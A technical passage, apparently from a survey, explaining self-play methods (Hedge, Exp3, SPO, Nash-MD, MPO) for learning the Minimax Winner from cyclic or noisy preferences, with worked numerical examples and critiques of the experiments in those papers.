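| Strategy after round 1 | 0.301 | 0.367 | 0.332 |
| Rewards in round 2 | −0.185 | 0.212 | −0.067 |
| Factor, exp(0.5 × reward) | 0.911 | 1.112 | 0.967 |
| Strategy after round 2 | 0.273 | 0.407 | 0.320 |

In round 1, the opponent plays each option equally often, so the rewards rank the options by Borda score, with b first, then c, then a. A reward model fitted once to evenly sampled comparisons would keep this ranking throughout training. Hedge instead recalculates the rewards every round. Option c's reward falls below zero in round 2 because b, which always beats c, has become more common.

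Both rounds lower the probability of a, even though the Minimax Winner gives it 5/12. This changes as c becomes rarer, because only c beats a. From round 7, a earns a positive reward.

For N options with margins between −1 and 1, Hedge's regret is at most

ln N / η + η × T / 2

The best fixed step size for a run of T rounds is √(2 ln N / T), which limits the best rival's margin against the average to the same value. Guaranteeing that no rival wins more than 51% of comparisons takes about 5,500 rounds with three options and about 34,500 with a thousand. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, but lowering the limit from 51% to 50.5% takes four times as many rounds.

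These figures assume the learner receives every option's exact reward in each round. With three options and a known table, solving the linear program would be much quicker than self-play.

### Why the strategy circles while its average settles

The next table continues the same run. Strategies are listed as percentages for a, b and c, and the win rates are those of the best single rival.

| Round | Current strategy | Rival's win rate | Average so far | Rival's win rate |
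|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33, 33, 33 | 60% | 33, 33, 33 | 60% |
| 10 | 25, 64, 11 | 57% | 26, 50, 24 | 57% |
| 20 | 56, 40, 4 | 58% | 33, 53, 15 | 53% |
| 30 | 59, 17, 24 | 71% | 43, 43, 13 | 52% |
| 40 | 13, 57, 30 | 63% | 40, 40, 20 | 52% |

The current strategy favours b, then a, then c, then b again, in the same order as the refitted reward models described earlier. Stopping at round 30 and keeping the current strategy would give a worse policy than the starting one, although the average by then is close to the Minimax Winner's 42%, 42% and 17%.

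The rewards never pull the current strategy toward the Minimax Winner. In this cycle the Minimax Winner ties with every strategy, so in every round

5/12 × r_t(a) + 5/12 × r_t(b) + 1/6 × r_t(c) = 0

Hedge adds η × r_t(x) to the logarithm of each probability before rescaling. With very small steps the rescaling has almost no effect, so this product stays constant:

p(a)^(5/12) × p(b)^(5/12) × p(c)^(1/6)

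The product is highest, about 0.358, at the Minimax Winner. It starts at 0.333, and a strategy that keeps it constant can only loop around the Minimax Winner. With larger steps, rescaling lowers the product a little each round. By round 40 it has fallen to 0.275, so the strategy is spiralling outward.

The average behaves differently because Hedge keeps a record of every past reward. After t rounds from a uniform start, an option's probability is proportional to

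exp(η × t × P(x, p̄))

where p̄ is the average so far. If an option kept beating the average by a fixed margin, this expression would grow exponentially, so the option would quickly gain probability until it lost its advantage.

The step size still has to suit the length of the run. With η fixed at 0.5, the regret bound cannot guarantee that a rival wins less than 62.5% of the time, however many rounds are run. The average strategy in the table does much better, but guaranteeing that requires a smaller step. Other update rules, such as Optimistic Mirror Descent, can make the current strategy converge too.

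Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on the kind of three-option cycles where their repeatedly refitted reward model had failed. They used a small neural network as the policy and PPO in place of Hedge, and scored each choice by its win rate against the policy's last 1,000 choices. Averaged over the whole run, the policy's choices matched the Minimax Winner almost exactly across a range of margins. This confirms the result for the average, but doesn't show that the final policy performed well.

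For a finite list of options, the average is easy to compute by keeping a running total of each option's probability. It is harder to compute for neural networks, because averaging two networks' parameters does not generally average their behaviour.

### Learning from one comparison at a time

A learner rarely has the exact reward of every option. More often, it gets a rater's preference between two options drawn from its current strategy. Swamy and colleagues show that self-play still works with these comparisons if the learner corrects for how often it draws each option.

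Suppose the learner uses the strategy after round 1 of the table, draws a and then b, and the rater prefers a. The learner estimates a's reward as 1/0.301, or about 3.3, and the reward of every other option as 0. The estimate for a is far too high, since its true reward is −0.185. But the learner draws a first only 30% of the time, and otherwise estimates its reward as 0. Dividing by 0.301 makes up for this, so the estimate is correct on average.

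The same comparison also gives an estimate for b. Because b lost after being drawn with probability 0.367, its estimated reward is −1/0.367, or about −2.7. Swamy and colleagues take a weighted average of the two sets of estimates, so with equal weights a gets 1.7, b gets −1.4 and c gets 0. They also add a small chance of choosing options uniformly at random. The average strategy's gap then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, as before.

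Hedge with estimates of this kind is called Exp3. Hilgendorf (2018) explains in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* that an option's probability under Exp3 can become tiny, and dividing by it produces enormous estimates. Regret can therefore be low on average but high in an unlucky run. A variant called Exp3.P deliberately biases the estimates, which gives a regret bound that holds with high probability.

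Seeing only one comparison also slows learning. Exp3's regret bound is larger than Hedge's by a factor of about √K, where K is the number of options, so reaching the same accuracy takes about K times as many rounds. With a thousand options, a task that takes Hedge tens of thousands of rounds would take Exp3 tens of millions of comparisons, which is too many for human raters but may be feasible for an automated judge.

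Swamy and colleagues point out that the learner can freeze its strategy, collect a batch of comparisons and then update once, instead of updating after every comparison. The guarantee still holds as long as the batch size grows more slowly than √T. Batching makes the method more practical with human raters, who cannot answer instantly.

### A faster rate when one option is clearly best

Self-play might seem wasteful when there is no cycle. Swamy and colleagues prove in Corollary 2.5 that it can then be much faster, with a gap that shrinks roughly in proportion to

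N / (Δ × T)

for N options, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of rounds halves this quantity, whereas it would reduce the usual bound by only about 30%.

The result requires one option, w, to beat every other option by a margin of at least Δ, while no margin between two of the other options exceeds Δ. To see why this helps, compare the reward of w with that of another option x. Against w itself, w earns 0 and x earns −Δ or less. Against any other option, w earns at least Δ and x earns at most Δ. The reward of w therefore exceeds that of x by at least

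Δ × p_t(w)

in every round. Under Hedge, w's probability starts at 1/N and never falls, so every other option becomes exponentially rare compared with w. After that, additional rounds add almost no regret. There is no circling, and the current strategy converges along with the average.

This condition is much stricter than having a Condorcet winner. In the election with 21 voters, C beats B by 11 to 10, a margin of 1/21, so Δ is at most 1/21. But B beats D unanimously, a margin of 1, so the condition fails. It can fail even when a Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly. Under such a model, the condition requires the gap in score between the best option and the runner-up to be at least as large as the gap between the runner-up and the worst option, which is unlikely in a long list of similar responses.

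The condition holds when raters always choose the option with the higher score, because every margin between options with different scores is then 1 or −1. It also holds when there is a unique best option and every comparison has the same chance of favoring the lower-scoring option. Swamy and colleagues say in their introduction that self-play matches the fast rate of standard methods when a reward function exists, but their theorem supports this only under the extra condition. Hedge may still converge quickly without the condition, since only the proof requires it.

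### Dueling bandits

Research on dueling bandits studies the same problem when options are compared in live use, as in a search engine's experiments on its users, so the learner should not often compare bad options. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes the usual measure of the loss from choosing worse options, called regret. The regret in each round is the average amount by which the best option would beat the two the learner chose. It is zero only when the learner compares the best option with itself, which gives it no new information.

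Many methods first search for the best option and then use it for all remaining rounds. Hilgendorf describes one, Interleaved Filter, which compares a current candidate with each remaining option in turn. It drops options that are clearly worse than the candidate and replaces the candidate when another option clearly beats it. This works if the options have a consistent order. In a cycle, the option that survives depends on the starting candidate and on which comparisons became clear first, and some discarded option would beat the survivor.

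Newer methods often still assume a Condorcet winner, as *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) does. The assumption greatly reduces regret. In *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026), regret grows as log T when preferences are fixed and a Condorcet winner exists, but as √(KT) when an adversary can change the preferences between rounds.

Without a Condorcet winner, there is no single best option to measure regret against. Dudík and colleagues therefore measure regret against the fixed rival that would have beaten the learner's choices by the most in total. Their sparring algorithm achieves regret of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, even if an adversary chooses the preferences.

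*Instance-dependent Regret Bounds for Dueling Bandits* (Balsubramani, Karnin and colleagues, 2016) improves on this when the Minimax Winner is unique and uses only a few options. If the winner mixes s options, the algorithm's regret is of order √(sT) plus a constant that depends on the problem's margins. The algorithm eliminates options and runs two learners against each other on the rest. In the search-engine data, the Minimax Winner nearly always consisted of one or three rankers. With three out of 136, the part of the bound that grows with T would be almost seven times smaller. The constant could cancel much of this benefit in a short run, presumably most when an option outside the mixture nearly ties with it and is hard to rule out.

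Eliminating options one by one is impractical when the options are policies, because there may be more policies than a computer could list. The sparring algorithm of Dudík and colleagues has the same problem, because it stores a weight for every policy. They offer two alternatives that first collect comparisons between randomly chosen actions, then solve the resulting game without collecting more. Both use an ordinary classification algorithm to find the best policy for a given set of losses, so neither has to list the policies.

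Random comparisons are less informative than ones the learner chooses, so more are needed. The number grows with the square of the number of actions, while for sparring it grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. Dudík and colleagues still consider this a reasonable tradeoff in industry, where existing systems often cannot change what they test from one comparison to the next. The method produces a mixture of policies, with up to one for each time the classification algorithm ran, and the developer has to store all of them.

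## Behaviour over time: non-Markovian and noisy preferences in control tasks

A robot makes hundreds of decisions in one episode, and a rater may be able to judge only the episode as a whole. Swamy and colleagues apply the Minimax Winner to such tasks by treating policies as the options and comparing the trajectories those policies produce.

### A game between policies

An episode lasts H steps. At each step the policy sees the current state and chooses an action, and the environment then moves to a new state, sometimes partly at random. Each player in the game picks a policy, and the payoff is the average margin between their trajectories, written ξ₁ and ξ₂:

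P(π₁, π₂) = average of P(ξ₁, ξ₂), where π₁ produces ξ₁ and π₂ produces ξ₂

The average is over the randomness in the policies and the environment. Swapping the two policies reverses the average's sign, so the game has a Minimax Winner for the same reasons as before.

This definition does not use rewards for single steps. In the earlier example of a listener who dislikes hearing the same song twice in a row, a two-song playlist is a two-step trajectory. XY and YX tie, and each beats both XX and YY. A policy that plays X and then Y never loses, so it is a Minimax Winner, and comparing complete playlists is enough to find it.

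Research on preference-based control usually makes stronger assumptions about preferences than the Minimax Winner requires. In its tests, *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) gives each step a hidden reward, adds up the rewards and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the totals, an approach it describes as standard practice.

Non-Markovian preferences alone do not require a Minimax Winner. *RLAF* (2025) uses a finite automaton, which moves between a few internal states as the agent completes parts of a task. The automaton generates preferences between trajectory segments, and the method fits a reward function to them. The paper proves that the resulting policy is nearly optimal for the non-Markovian goal if the preferences are consistent, the reward function is flexible enough and the agent explores enough. The game between policies doesn't need consistent preferences, so it can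 also handle cyclic preferences between trajectories.

### When averaging policies requires memory

Self-play produces an average of many policies, and the learner needs a way to act on it. Suppose an episode has two steps, both in the same state. One policy always goes left and another always goes right. The table shows two ways of averaging them.

| Method | Left, left | Right, right | One of each |
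|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin once per episode | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A policy that uses only the current state cannot produce the first row, because at the second step it has no record of the earlier direction it needs to repeat.

The difference matters when raters care about how the steps relate to each other. Suppose they always prefer a trajectory that stays in one direction over one that changes direction, and are otherwise indifferent. A policy that always goes left then beats the policy in the second row 75% of the time, because it wins whenever that policy changes direction and ties otherwise.

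In this case the learner could always go left. That stops working if there is a third direction, straight ahead, and the steady trajectories form a cycle in which left beats right, right beats straight and straight beats left. The Minimax Winner then picks one of the three directions with equal probability at the start of each episode and keeps to it. A policy without memory that picks a direction at random at every step stays steady in only a third of its episodes, and always going left beats it 83% of the time. Other policies without memory also fail, because those that randomise sometimes change direction, and those that don't lose every time to one of the other directions.

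A history-dependent policy conditions on every earlier state and action, so it can choose a direction at random and then stick to it. It can imitate any mixture of policies in the same way, by giving each one a weight at every step that reflects how likely that policy was to produce the history so far. After one step to the left, for example, a policy that always goes right gets a weight of zero.

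Swamy and colleagues treat this inconsistently. They define policies as rules that depend only on the current state and say that any distribution over such policies can be reduced to a single one, which is false in the example above. Their convergence proof avoids the problem by using history-dependent policies, but their experiments use policies that depend only on the current state. Another solution would be to keep several policies and draw one at the start of each episode, but that takes more storage.

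Memory would not be necessary if preferences depended only on expected total reward. That total depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each state at each step, and a policy without memory that knows the current step can match those frequencies.

### Noise that leaves the winner unchanged

Raters also make mistakes. Suppose each label has the same probability e of coming out reversed, whichever trajectories the rater is comparing. If the rater truly prefers x to y with probability p, the recorded margin is

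2 × [(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p)] − 1 = (1 − 2e) × (2p − 1)

The noise therefore multiplies every margin by 1 − 2e. Margins between policies are averages of margins between trajectories, so they shrink by the same factor. Scaling all the margins by the same positive number doesn't change the Minimax Winner, so the winner stays the same as long as e is below 1/2. At 1/2 the labels are random and every policy ties, and above 1/2 the raters' preferences are reversed in the labels on average.

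However, learning is slower because the margins shrink while the sampling error in each estimate stays about the same. Reaching the same accuracy therefore takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons.

| Chance of a flipped label | Margins multiplied by | Comparisons multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 |

Noise that differs from pair to pair can change the Minimax Winner. In the worked example, suppose raters make mistakes only when comparing b with c, 25% of the time. The margin between b and c falls from 1 to 0.5, and the Minimax Winner changes from 42% a, 42% b and 17% c to 26% a, 53% b and 21% c. The share of b rises even though the noise makes b look weaker against c.

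Uneven noise is less of a problem when one option truly beats all the others. Errors in fewer than half the comparisons of each pair don't change which option wins the majority, so the Condorcet winner stays the same. A reward model can still rank the wrong option first. Suppose a is truly better than b and b is truly better than c, but a is hard to judge, so raters correctly choose it only 55% of the time against b and 60% against c. They always choose b over c. Option b then has a higher average win rate than a, 72.5% against 57.5%, so a reward model fitted to evenly sampled comparisons ranks b first, even though the Minimax Winner is still a.

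This protection applies to single options, but not to policies with random outcomes. The margin between two such policies is an average over many pairs of trajectories, so noise can reverse its sign by weakening one policy's wins more than the other's.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that mistakes are more common when two scores are close. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) points out that this is one particular noise structure, and describes a separate method for learning from noise-free preferences.

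### Win rate and expected reward

Swamy and colleagues say that if some reward function explains the preferences, the Minimax Winner is the optimal policy for that reward. This is true when each option has one fixed score, but it can fail when a policy's results vary by chance.

A trajectory's return is its total reward. Suppose raters always prefer the trajectory with the higher return. Each policy below produces one of three returns with equal probability.

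| Policy | Possible returns | Average return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | Beats B 5 times in 9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | Beats C 5 times in 9 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | Beats A 5 times in 9 |

A's returns of 2 and 4 each beat only B's return of 1, while A's 9 beats all three of B's returns, so A wins five of the nine comparisons. The policies form a cycle even though raters never make a mistake and a reward function explains every comparison between trajectories. If these are the only policies available, the Minimax Winner uses each a third of the time.

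That doesn't lower the average return in this example, because all three have the same average. But if A's best return were 12 instead of 9, its average would rise to 6 and its win rates would stay the same. Choosing only A would then maximize expected reward, while the Minimax Winner would still use all three equally and average 5.33.

Even with only two policies, the Minimax Winner can choose the one with the lower average return. Suppose the first policy always earns 5, and the second earns 6 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3.6. The second policy wins 60% of comparisons, so the Minimax Winner always uses it. If a return of 0 means that the robot fell over, most people would presumably prefer the first.

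A reward model would not necessarily do better. When raters always choose the higher return, their choices are the same whether A's best trajectory earns 9 or 12, so no method could learn the difference from these comparisons alone. Noisy Bradley-Terry choices do contain some information about the difference, because raters make fewer mistakes when the gap between returns is larger.

The two goals agree in some important cases. If one policy is at least as likely as every rival to exceed any given return, it has the highest average return and wins at least half its comparisons. This includes any deterministic task in which one policy always achieves the best possible trajectory. The goals also agree if the margin between two trajectories is proportional to the difference between their returns, because the margin between two policies is then proportional to the difference between their average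 returns.

### The algorithm with a guarantee

The one-player proof allows SPO to train a single policy against itself. Running Hedge over a list of all policies would still be hopeless, because there are far too many to list. Swamy and colleagues instead run a small copy of Hedge over the available actions at every possible history. Each round has three steps:

1. Give every trajectory a reward equal to its average margin against the current policy's trajectories.
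2. For every history and action, find the average reward of trajectories that continue with that action and then follow the current policy. Subtract the current policy's average over all actions at that history. The difference is the action's advantage.
3. Multiply the action's probability by exp(η × advantage), where η is the step size, and rescale so that the probabilities at each history add up to 1.

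The policy starts by choosing every action with equal probability. After T rounds, the algorithm returns a mixture of all the policies from the run, with one of them drawn for each episode. If |A| is the number of actions and the step size is suitable, the mixture's equilibrium gap is at most

8H × √(ln |A| / T)

Hedge's regret at any one history is at most 4√(T ln |A|). The difference in expected reward between two policies equals a sum of advantages over the H steps, so the regret of the whole policy is at most H times this bound. The bound in the one-player result is twice the whole policy's regret divided by T.

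In a task with 10 steps and four actions, the gap must be at most 0.04 to guarantee that no rival wins more than 51% of comparisons, which takes about 5.5 million rounds. The number of rounds grows with the square of the episode's length, so a task with 1,000 steps would take about 55 billion.

Each round also takes a lot of computation because the algorithm has to update every history. Even if the environment has no randomness, a 10-step task with four actions has about 350,000 histories. The theorem shows that self-play converges for behaviour over time, but this version takes too much computation to run on a realistic robot.

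### The version for real tasks

The practical version of SPO replaces the many copies of Hedge with a neural network policy trained by an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. This substitution has some theoretical support. For certain kinds of policy, the procedure above is identical to the natural policy gradient, which PPO approximates. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common algorithm for controlling simulated robots, also approximates the procedure.

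SPO keeps a queue of past trajectories, usually between 10 and 100, to avoid sampling many new ones for every update. The current policy produces one trajectory, and the rater or an automatic preference function compares it with each one in the queue. The new trajectory's reward is its average margin across these comparisons. It then replaces the oldest trajectory in the queue, and the reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy.

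Suppose a new trajectory beats seven of the ten in the queue and loses to three, so its average margin is 0.4. If the episode has 1,000 steps, SPO gives each step a reward of 0.0004.

Splitting the reward evenly across the steps doesn't change which policy is best, because the step rewards still add up to the original 0.4. But every step gets the same credit, whether it helped or not. If a robot walks well for 900 steps and then falls, each step that caused the fall gets the same reward as each step of good walking. The learner needs many episodes to work out which actions tend to appear in winning trajectories.

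The split also makes the task harder for the critic, a network that predicts future reward from the current state, because a trajectory's win rate may depend on earlier events that the current state doesn't show. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this but report that splitting the reward still made learning significantly faster.

The queue's trajectories come from slightly older policies, so the opponent lags behind the learner. A longer queue gives a more precise win rate, but it makes the opponent more outdated and requires more comparisons. With a queue of 10, a thousand episodes need 10,000 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took about four seconds to compare clips of one or two seconds. At that rate, the 10,000 comparisons would take 11 hours, and a queue of 100 would take 111 hours. Whole episodes would take longer to watch.

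The practical version returns the single policy that did best on validation data, but the theorem covers only the mixture of all the policies. The difference may not matter much when one policy is clearly best. In a cycle, however, every fixed choice loses to another, so which policy looks best depends on the opponents in the validation data. In the earlier Hedge run on the worked example, no individual strategy in the table did as well as the average after 40 rounds.

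### Why the policy needs feedback on its own behaviour

SPO compares trajectories that the policy has recently produced. Swamy and colleagues argue that this protects against compounding errors, where one mistake takes a policy into a situation its training data didn't cover and leads to further mistakes.

One example of the problem is the sentence "The ___ orbits around the ___", which a policy completes with Earth, Sun or Moon. In every comparison in the dataset, raters prefer "The Moon orbits around the Earth" to "The Moon orbits around the Sun". The policy usually begins with Moon but occasionally begins with Earth.

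One rule for filling the second blank always chooses Earth. Another chooses Earth after Moon and Sun after Earth. Both rules give identical probabilities to the two sentences in the dataset, so DPO, which uses only those probabilities, gives both rules the same loss. But the first rule sometimes produces "The Earth orbits around the Earth".

If raters compared the policy's own outputs, they would eventually see sentences that begin with Earth and could prefer the correct one. Longer tasks give the policy more chances to reach situations its dataset doesn't cover. These are reasons to collect feedback during training, but they don't favour the Minimax Winner in particular. Swamy and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with a reward model has the same protection if the policy generates its own trajectories during training.

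### How the experiments compared the methods

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO against a reward model on simulated tasks. All the preferences came from formulas rather than human raters. Both methods used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and the same policy and critic network sizes. They differed only in how they calculated the reward for a trajectory.

The researchers trained the reward model to score each step from the current state and action, fitting the sum of these scores to comparisons of whole trajectories. In the robot tasks, they updated it after every 256 policy updates. Like SPO, it could get new comparisons throughout training.

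This made the baseline stronger than standard RLHF, which usually fits the reward model once. Freezing the reward model partway through training consistently worsened the baseline's results. However, the baseline left out several refinements from earlier work, such as combining several reward models or choosing the most informative comparisons. Earlier methods also often compared short clips, which give more detailed feedback than whole trajectories. When the researchers tried clips, they helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

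The comparison measured how quickly each method learned when comparisons were cheap. It did not measure how many human judgements each would need.

### Cycles between three options and around a circle

In the three-option experiments from the section on self-play, each population had three groups of raters, and each group cared about only one pair of options, as in Munos and colleagues' example. Each option's probability in the Minimax Winner then equals the share of raters who care only about the other two.

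Swamy and colleagues describe each group's preferences as transitive. These preferences contain no cycle, but no set of scores can express them. If a rater prefers option b to option c and is indifferent about the other pairs, option a would need the same score as both b and c, even though b must score higher than c.

The second test with cyclic preferences used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a flat surface. The preference depended only on where the robot finished. Direction counted for 70%, and on direction a trajectory lost to any that finished within 45 degrees ahead of it around the circle. Distance counted for the other 30%, and finishing farther from the starting point was better, up to a radius of 10.

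Every direction therefore loses to one slightly farther round. The researchers could not calculate the exact Minimax Winner, but the symmetry of the preference implies that the winner should choose all directions equally often and stay away from the centre.

The robot's final position, recorded every 100,000 training steps, traced a circle with a radius of about 10 as training progressed. Runs with other random seeds gave similar results. On average, the positions match the expected solution.

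The evidence is weaker for any individual policy. Successive positions swept steadily around the circle, which suggests that the policy mostly headed one way at any given time. If it had already been choosing all directions equally often, the positions would have scattered around the circle at random. A rival that stopped slightly ahead of such a policy would win on direction almost every time.

The preference code in the appendix also isn't antisymmetric. If two trajectories both finish beyond the radius of 10, the distance part favours whichever the program lists first. The existence proof and the one-player proof both require antisymmetry, so they don't cover the preference as coded. Subtracting the score for the reverse order would fix this.

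### Tasks with a true reward

The next experiments used robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated tasks with built-in reward functions. The preference function always chose the trajectory with the higher total reward, and the researchers ran ten random seeds.

SPO matched or beat the reward model on these tasks, even though it gave every step in an episode the same reward. The tasks should suit a reward model, because a function that scores single steps explains all the preferences, and a model that learned this function could assign credit to individual steps.

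Swamy and colleagues connect this with their theorem about faster convergence when one option is clearly best. That connection is loose, because when returns vary by chance, policies might not meet the theorem's strict margin condition even if every trajectory comparison is correct. A simpler explanation may be that the reward model was still learning its scores while the policy used them, whereas SPO had direct access to correct comparisons.

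### Flipped labels

For the noisy tasks, the researchers reversed each label with a fixed probability. SPO performed about as well as the reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. They concluded that learning a model can help substantially when feedback is noisy.

Other parts of the paper are more favourable to SPO. Swamy and colleagues write in the caption to an opening figure that SPO learns more reliably than reward models under stochastic preferences, and in the abstract of the published version they describe the method as robust to such preferences. The figure may show a task on which SPO did learn more reliably, but it doesn't represent the results as a whole.

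Noise can leave the Minimax Winner unchanged and still make it harder to find, so the invariance result is consistent with these findings. The table shows why a short queue causes trouble. It lists the average reward, and the typical random error in that reward, for a trajectory that is truly better than everything in the queue.

| Chance of a flipped label | Average reward | Error with a queue of 10 | Error with a queue of 100 |
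|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

With 40% of labels flipped and a queue of 10, the typical error is larger than the reward. A reward model learns from many trajectories at once, so individual mistakes partly cancel out, while SPO relies on a few comparisons for each trajectory. Swamy and colleagues suggest training a preference model during self-play, which could average out the noise in the same way without assuming that every trajectory has one score.

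The flipped labels are meant to represent disagreement between annotators. Real annotators would probably disagree more about some pairs than others, which could change the Minimax Winner, whereas flipping labels independently at a constant rate cannot.

### A limit on the last quarter

In the final set of tasks, the robot had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its total for the last quarter of the episode below a limit, r_max. The best behaviour is to maximise reward for the first three quarters and then limit it to stay below r_max.

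A policy that earned reward at a steady rate could collect at most 4 × r_max without breaking the limit. To exceed that total, it must change its behaviour near the end. This is difficult for a policy that depends only on the current state, because the state may not show how much time has passed. The policy has to learn a pattern of movement in which the state indicates when to slow down.

Over ten seeds, SPO consistently passed the 4 × r_max threshold, while the reward model often failed to reach it. The result shows that a policy without explicit memory can sometimes learn time-dependent behaviour if it gets feedback on the whole trajectory.

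This result is weaker evidence against reward models in general. The baseline scored each step from the current state and action, so it could not represent a limit that applies only to the last quarter unless the state contained a clock. A model that scored complete trajectories could represent it, because these preferences contain no cycle and the researchers generated them from a score for each trajectory. A fairer test would compare SPO with such a model.

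## Training language models toward the Minimax Winner

A chatbot's complete response can count as one option, so a language model doesn't need the step-by-step treatment that SPO gives a robot. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, which is too many to compare them all. Training methods therefore sample responses from the model and use comparisons between them.

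### A game for each prompt

Each prompt has its own preference function and therefore its own game. Two policies each write a response to the prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Munos and colleagues, who proposed training language models this way, also charged both players for moving away from the reference policy:

payoff = Pr(π₁ beats π₂) − λ × KL(π₁ ‖ reference) + λ × KL(π₂ ‖ reference)

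The first player chooses π₁ to raise the payoff and the second chooses π₂ to lower it, so each is penalized for its own distance from the reference policy. As in standard RLHF, λ is the strength of the penalty.

The penalty is used mainly because a preference model usually replaces the raters, and it is most reliable on responses like those in its training data. A policy that moves far from the reference policy can learn to produce responses that the preference model wrongly favours, a problem known as reward hacking. The penalty also leaves the game with exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy, according to a proof cited in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

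At this equilibrium, the policy is the best reply to itself. Let w(y) be the rate at which response y beats the equilibrium policy π. Moving a tiny amount of probability ε from response b to response a raises the policy's win rate by ε × (w(a) − w(b)). It also raises the penalty by

ε × λ × [log(π(a)/reference(a)) − log(π(b)/reference(b))]

If these two amounts differed, the player could gain by moving probability one way or the other. They must therefore be equal for every pair of responses, which gives

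π(y) ∝ reference(y) × exp(w(y)/λ)

Standard RLHF uses the same formula with a reward model's score in place of w(y). Unlike that score, w(y) changes as the policy changes.

Suppose raters prefer response a to response b 70% of the time, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/2. Against any opponent, a's win rate is 0.2 higher than b's. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, a is therefore e² (about 7.4) times as likely as b, so its probability is 0.88. Without the penalty, the Minimax Winner would always choose a.

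The next table gives the equilibrium for the earlier example, where a beats b 70% of the time, b always beats c, and c always beats a. The reference policy gives each option a probability of 1/3.

| Penalty strength | a | b | c | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 31% | 37% | 32% | 60.1% |
| λ = 0.1 | 34% | 46% | 19% | 52.7% |
| λ = 0.01 | 41% | 42% | 17% | 50.2% |
| No penalty | 42% | 42% | 17% | 50% |

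As the penalty weakens, the equilibrium approaches the Minimax Winner. In this example, a policy trained on a reward model never approaches it, and at every penalty strength some rival beats that policy at least 58% of the time.

The penalty also weakens the guarantee. The equilibrium policy secures a payoff of at least 1/2, but this payoff includes the penalties, so a rival's win rate can be as high as

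1/2 + λ × [KL(rival ‖ reference) − KL(π ‖ reference)]

If a rival always gives a response that the reference policy produces one time in a million, its KL term is 13.8. With λ = 0.01, the rival could win up to about 64% of comparisons, and with λ = 0.1 the formula sets no limit. Long responses are usually much rarer than one in a million, so the guarantee mainly covers rivals that behave like the reference policy.

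### Making the last policy converge

Hedge without a penalty circles around the Minimax Winner, and only the average of its policies converges. Using that average requires storing every policy from the run, so developers would much rather keep only the final policy, called the last iterate.

Adding the penalty to Hedge gives this update, where w(y) is now the win rate against the current policy and η is the step size:

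new(y) ∝ reference(y)^(ηλ) × current(y)^(1 − ηλ) × exp(η × w(y))

If the policy stops changing, the new and current policies are equal, and the formula reduces to the equilibrium condition above. The reference term pulls every policy slightly toward the same point, so the policies spiral inward instead of circling. The table repeats the earlier Hedge run on the worked example and adds a run with λ = 0.1 and the same step. Each policy is shown as percentages for a, b and c.

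| Round | No penalty | Rival's win rate | λ = 0.1 | Rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33, 33, 33 | 60% | 33, 33, 33 | 60% |
| 10 | 25, 64, 11 | 57% | 28, 55, 18 | 53% |
| 20 | 56, 40, 4 | 58% | 38, 45, 17 | 51% |
| 30 | 59, 17, 24 | 71% | 34, 46, 21 | 54% |
| 40 | 13, 57, 30 | 63% | 34, 47, 19 | 53% |

By round 40, the penalised policy is within one percentage point of its equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens in general if the steps shrink over time. After T rounds, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most

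32C² / (λ² × (T + 1))

where C is 1 or slightly more unless the policy moves very far from the reference. With λ = 0.1 and C = 1, it takes about 32,000 rounds to bring this limit below 0.1. Language-model experiments typically run three or four rounds, each with many gradient steps, so the theorem doesn't show that their final policies are near the equilibrium.

Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD algorithm applies the penalty in a slightly different place. It first mixes the current policy with the reference policy by multiplying powers of their probabilities, as in the first two factors of the update above. It then takes a Hedge step from this mixture, which also serves as the opponent. The last policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. The mixture is hard to sample from, because turning the products into probabilities requires summing over all possible responses. In practice,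 Munos and colleagues mix the two models' probabilities one token at a time, which gives a different distribution over whole responses.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) object in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that a penalised equilibrium doesn't fully reflect people's preferences. Their method, MPO, keeps the reference policy (the "magnet") fixed until the trained policy reaches the penalised equilibrium, then makes that equilibrium the new reference policy and repeats. They prove that these equilibria converge to the equilibrium of the original game, which has no penalty. In the worked example with λ = 0.1, the best rival wins 52.7% of comparisons against the first equilibrium, 51.4% against the second and 50.6% against the third.

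The version they run on language models is simpler, and the proof doesn't seem to cover it. To save memory, it keeps one frozen copy of the policy and uses it as both the magnet and the opponent. If training runs to convergence between updates of this copy, the result is

new(y) ∝ frozen(y) × exp(w(y)/λ)

where w(y) is the win rate against the frozen copy. This is Hedge without a penalty, with a step size of 1/λ, and its last iterate can circle.

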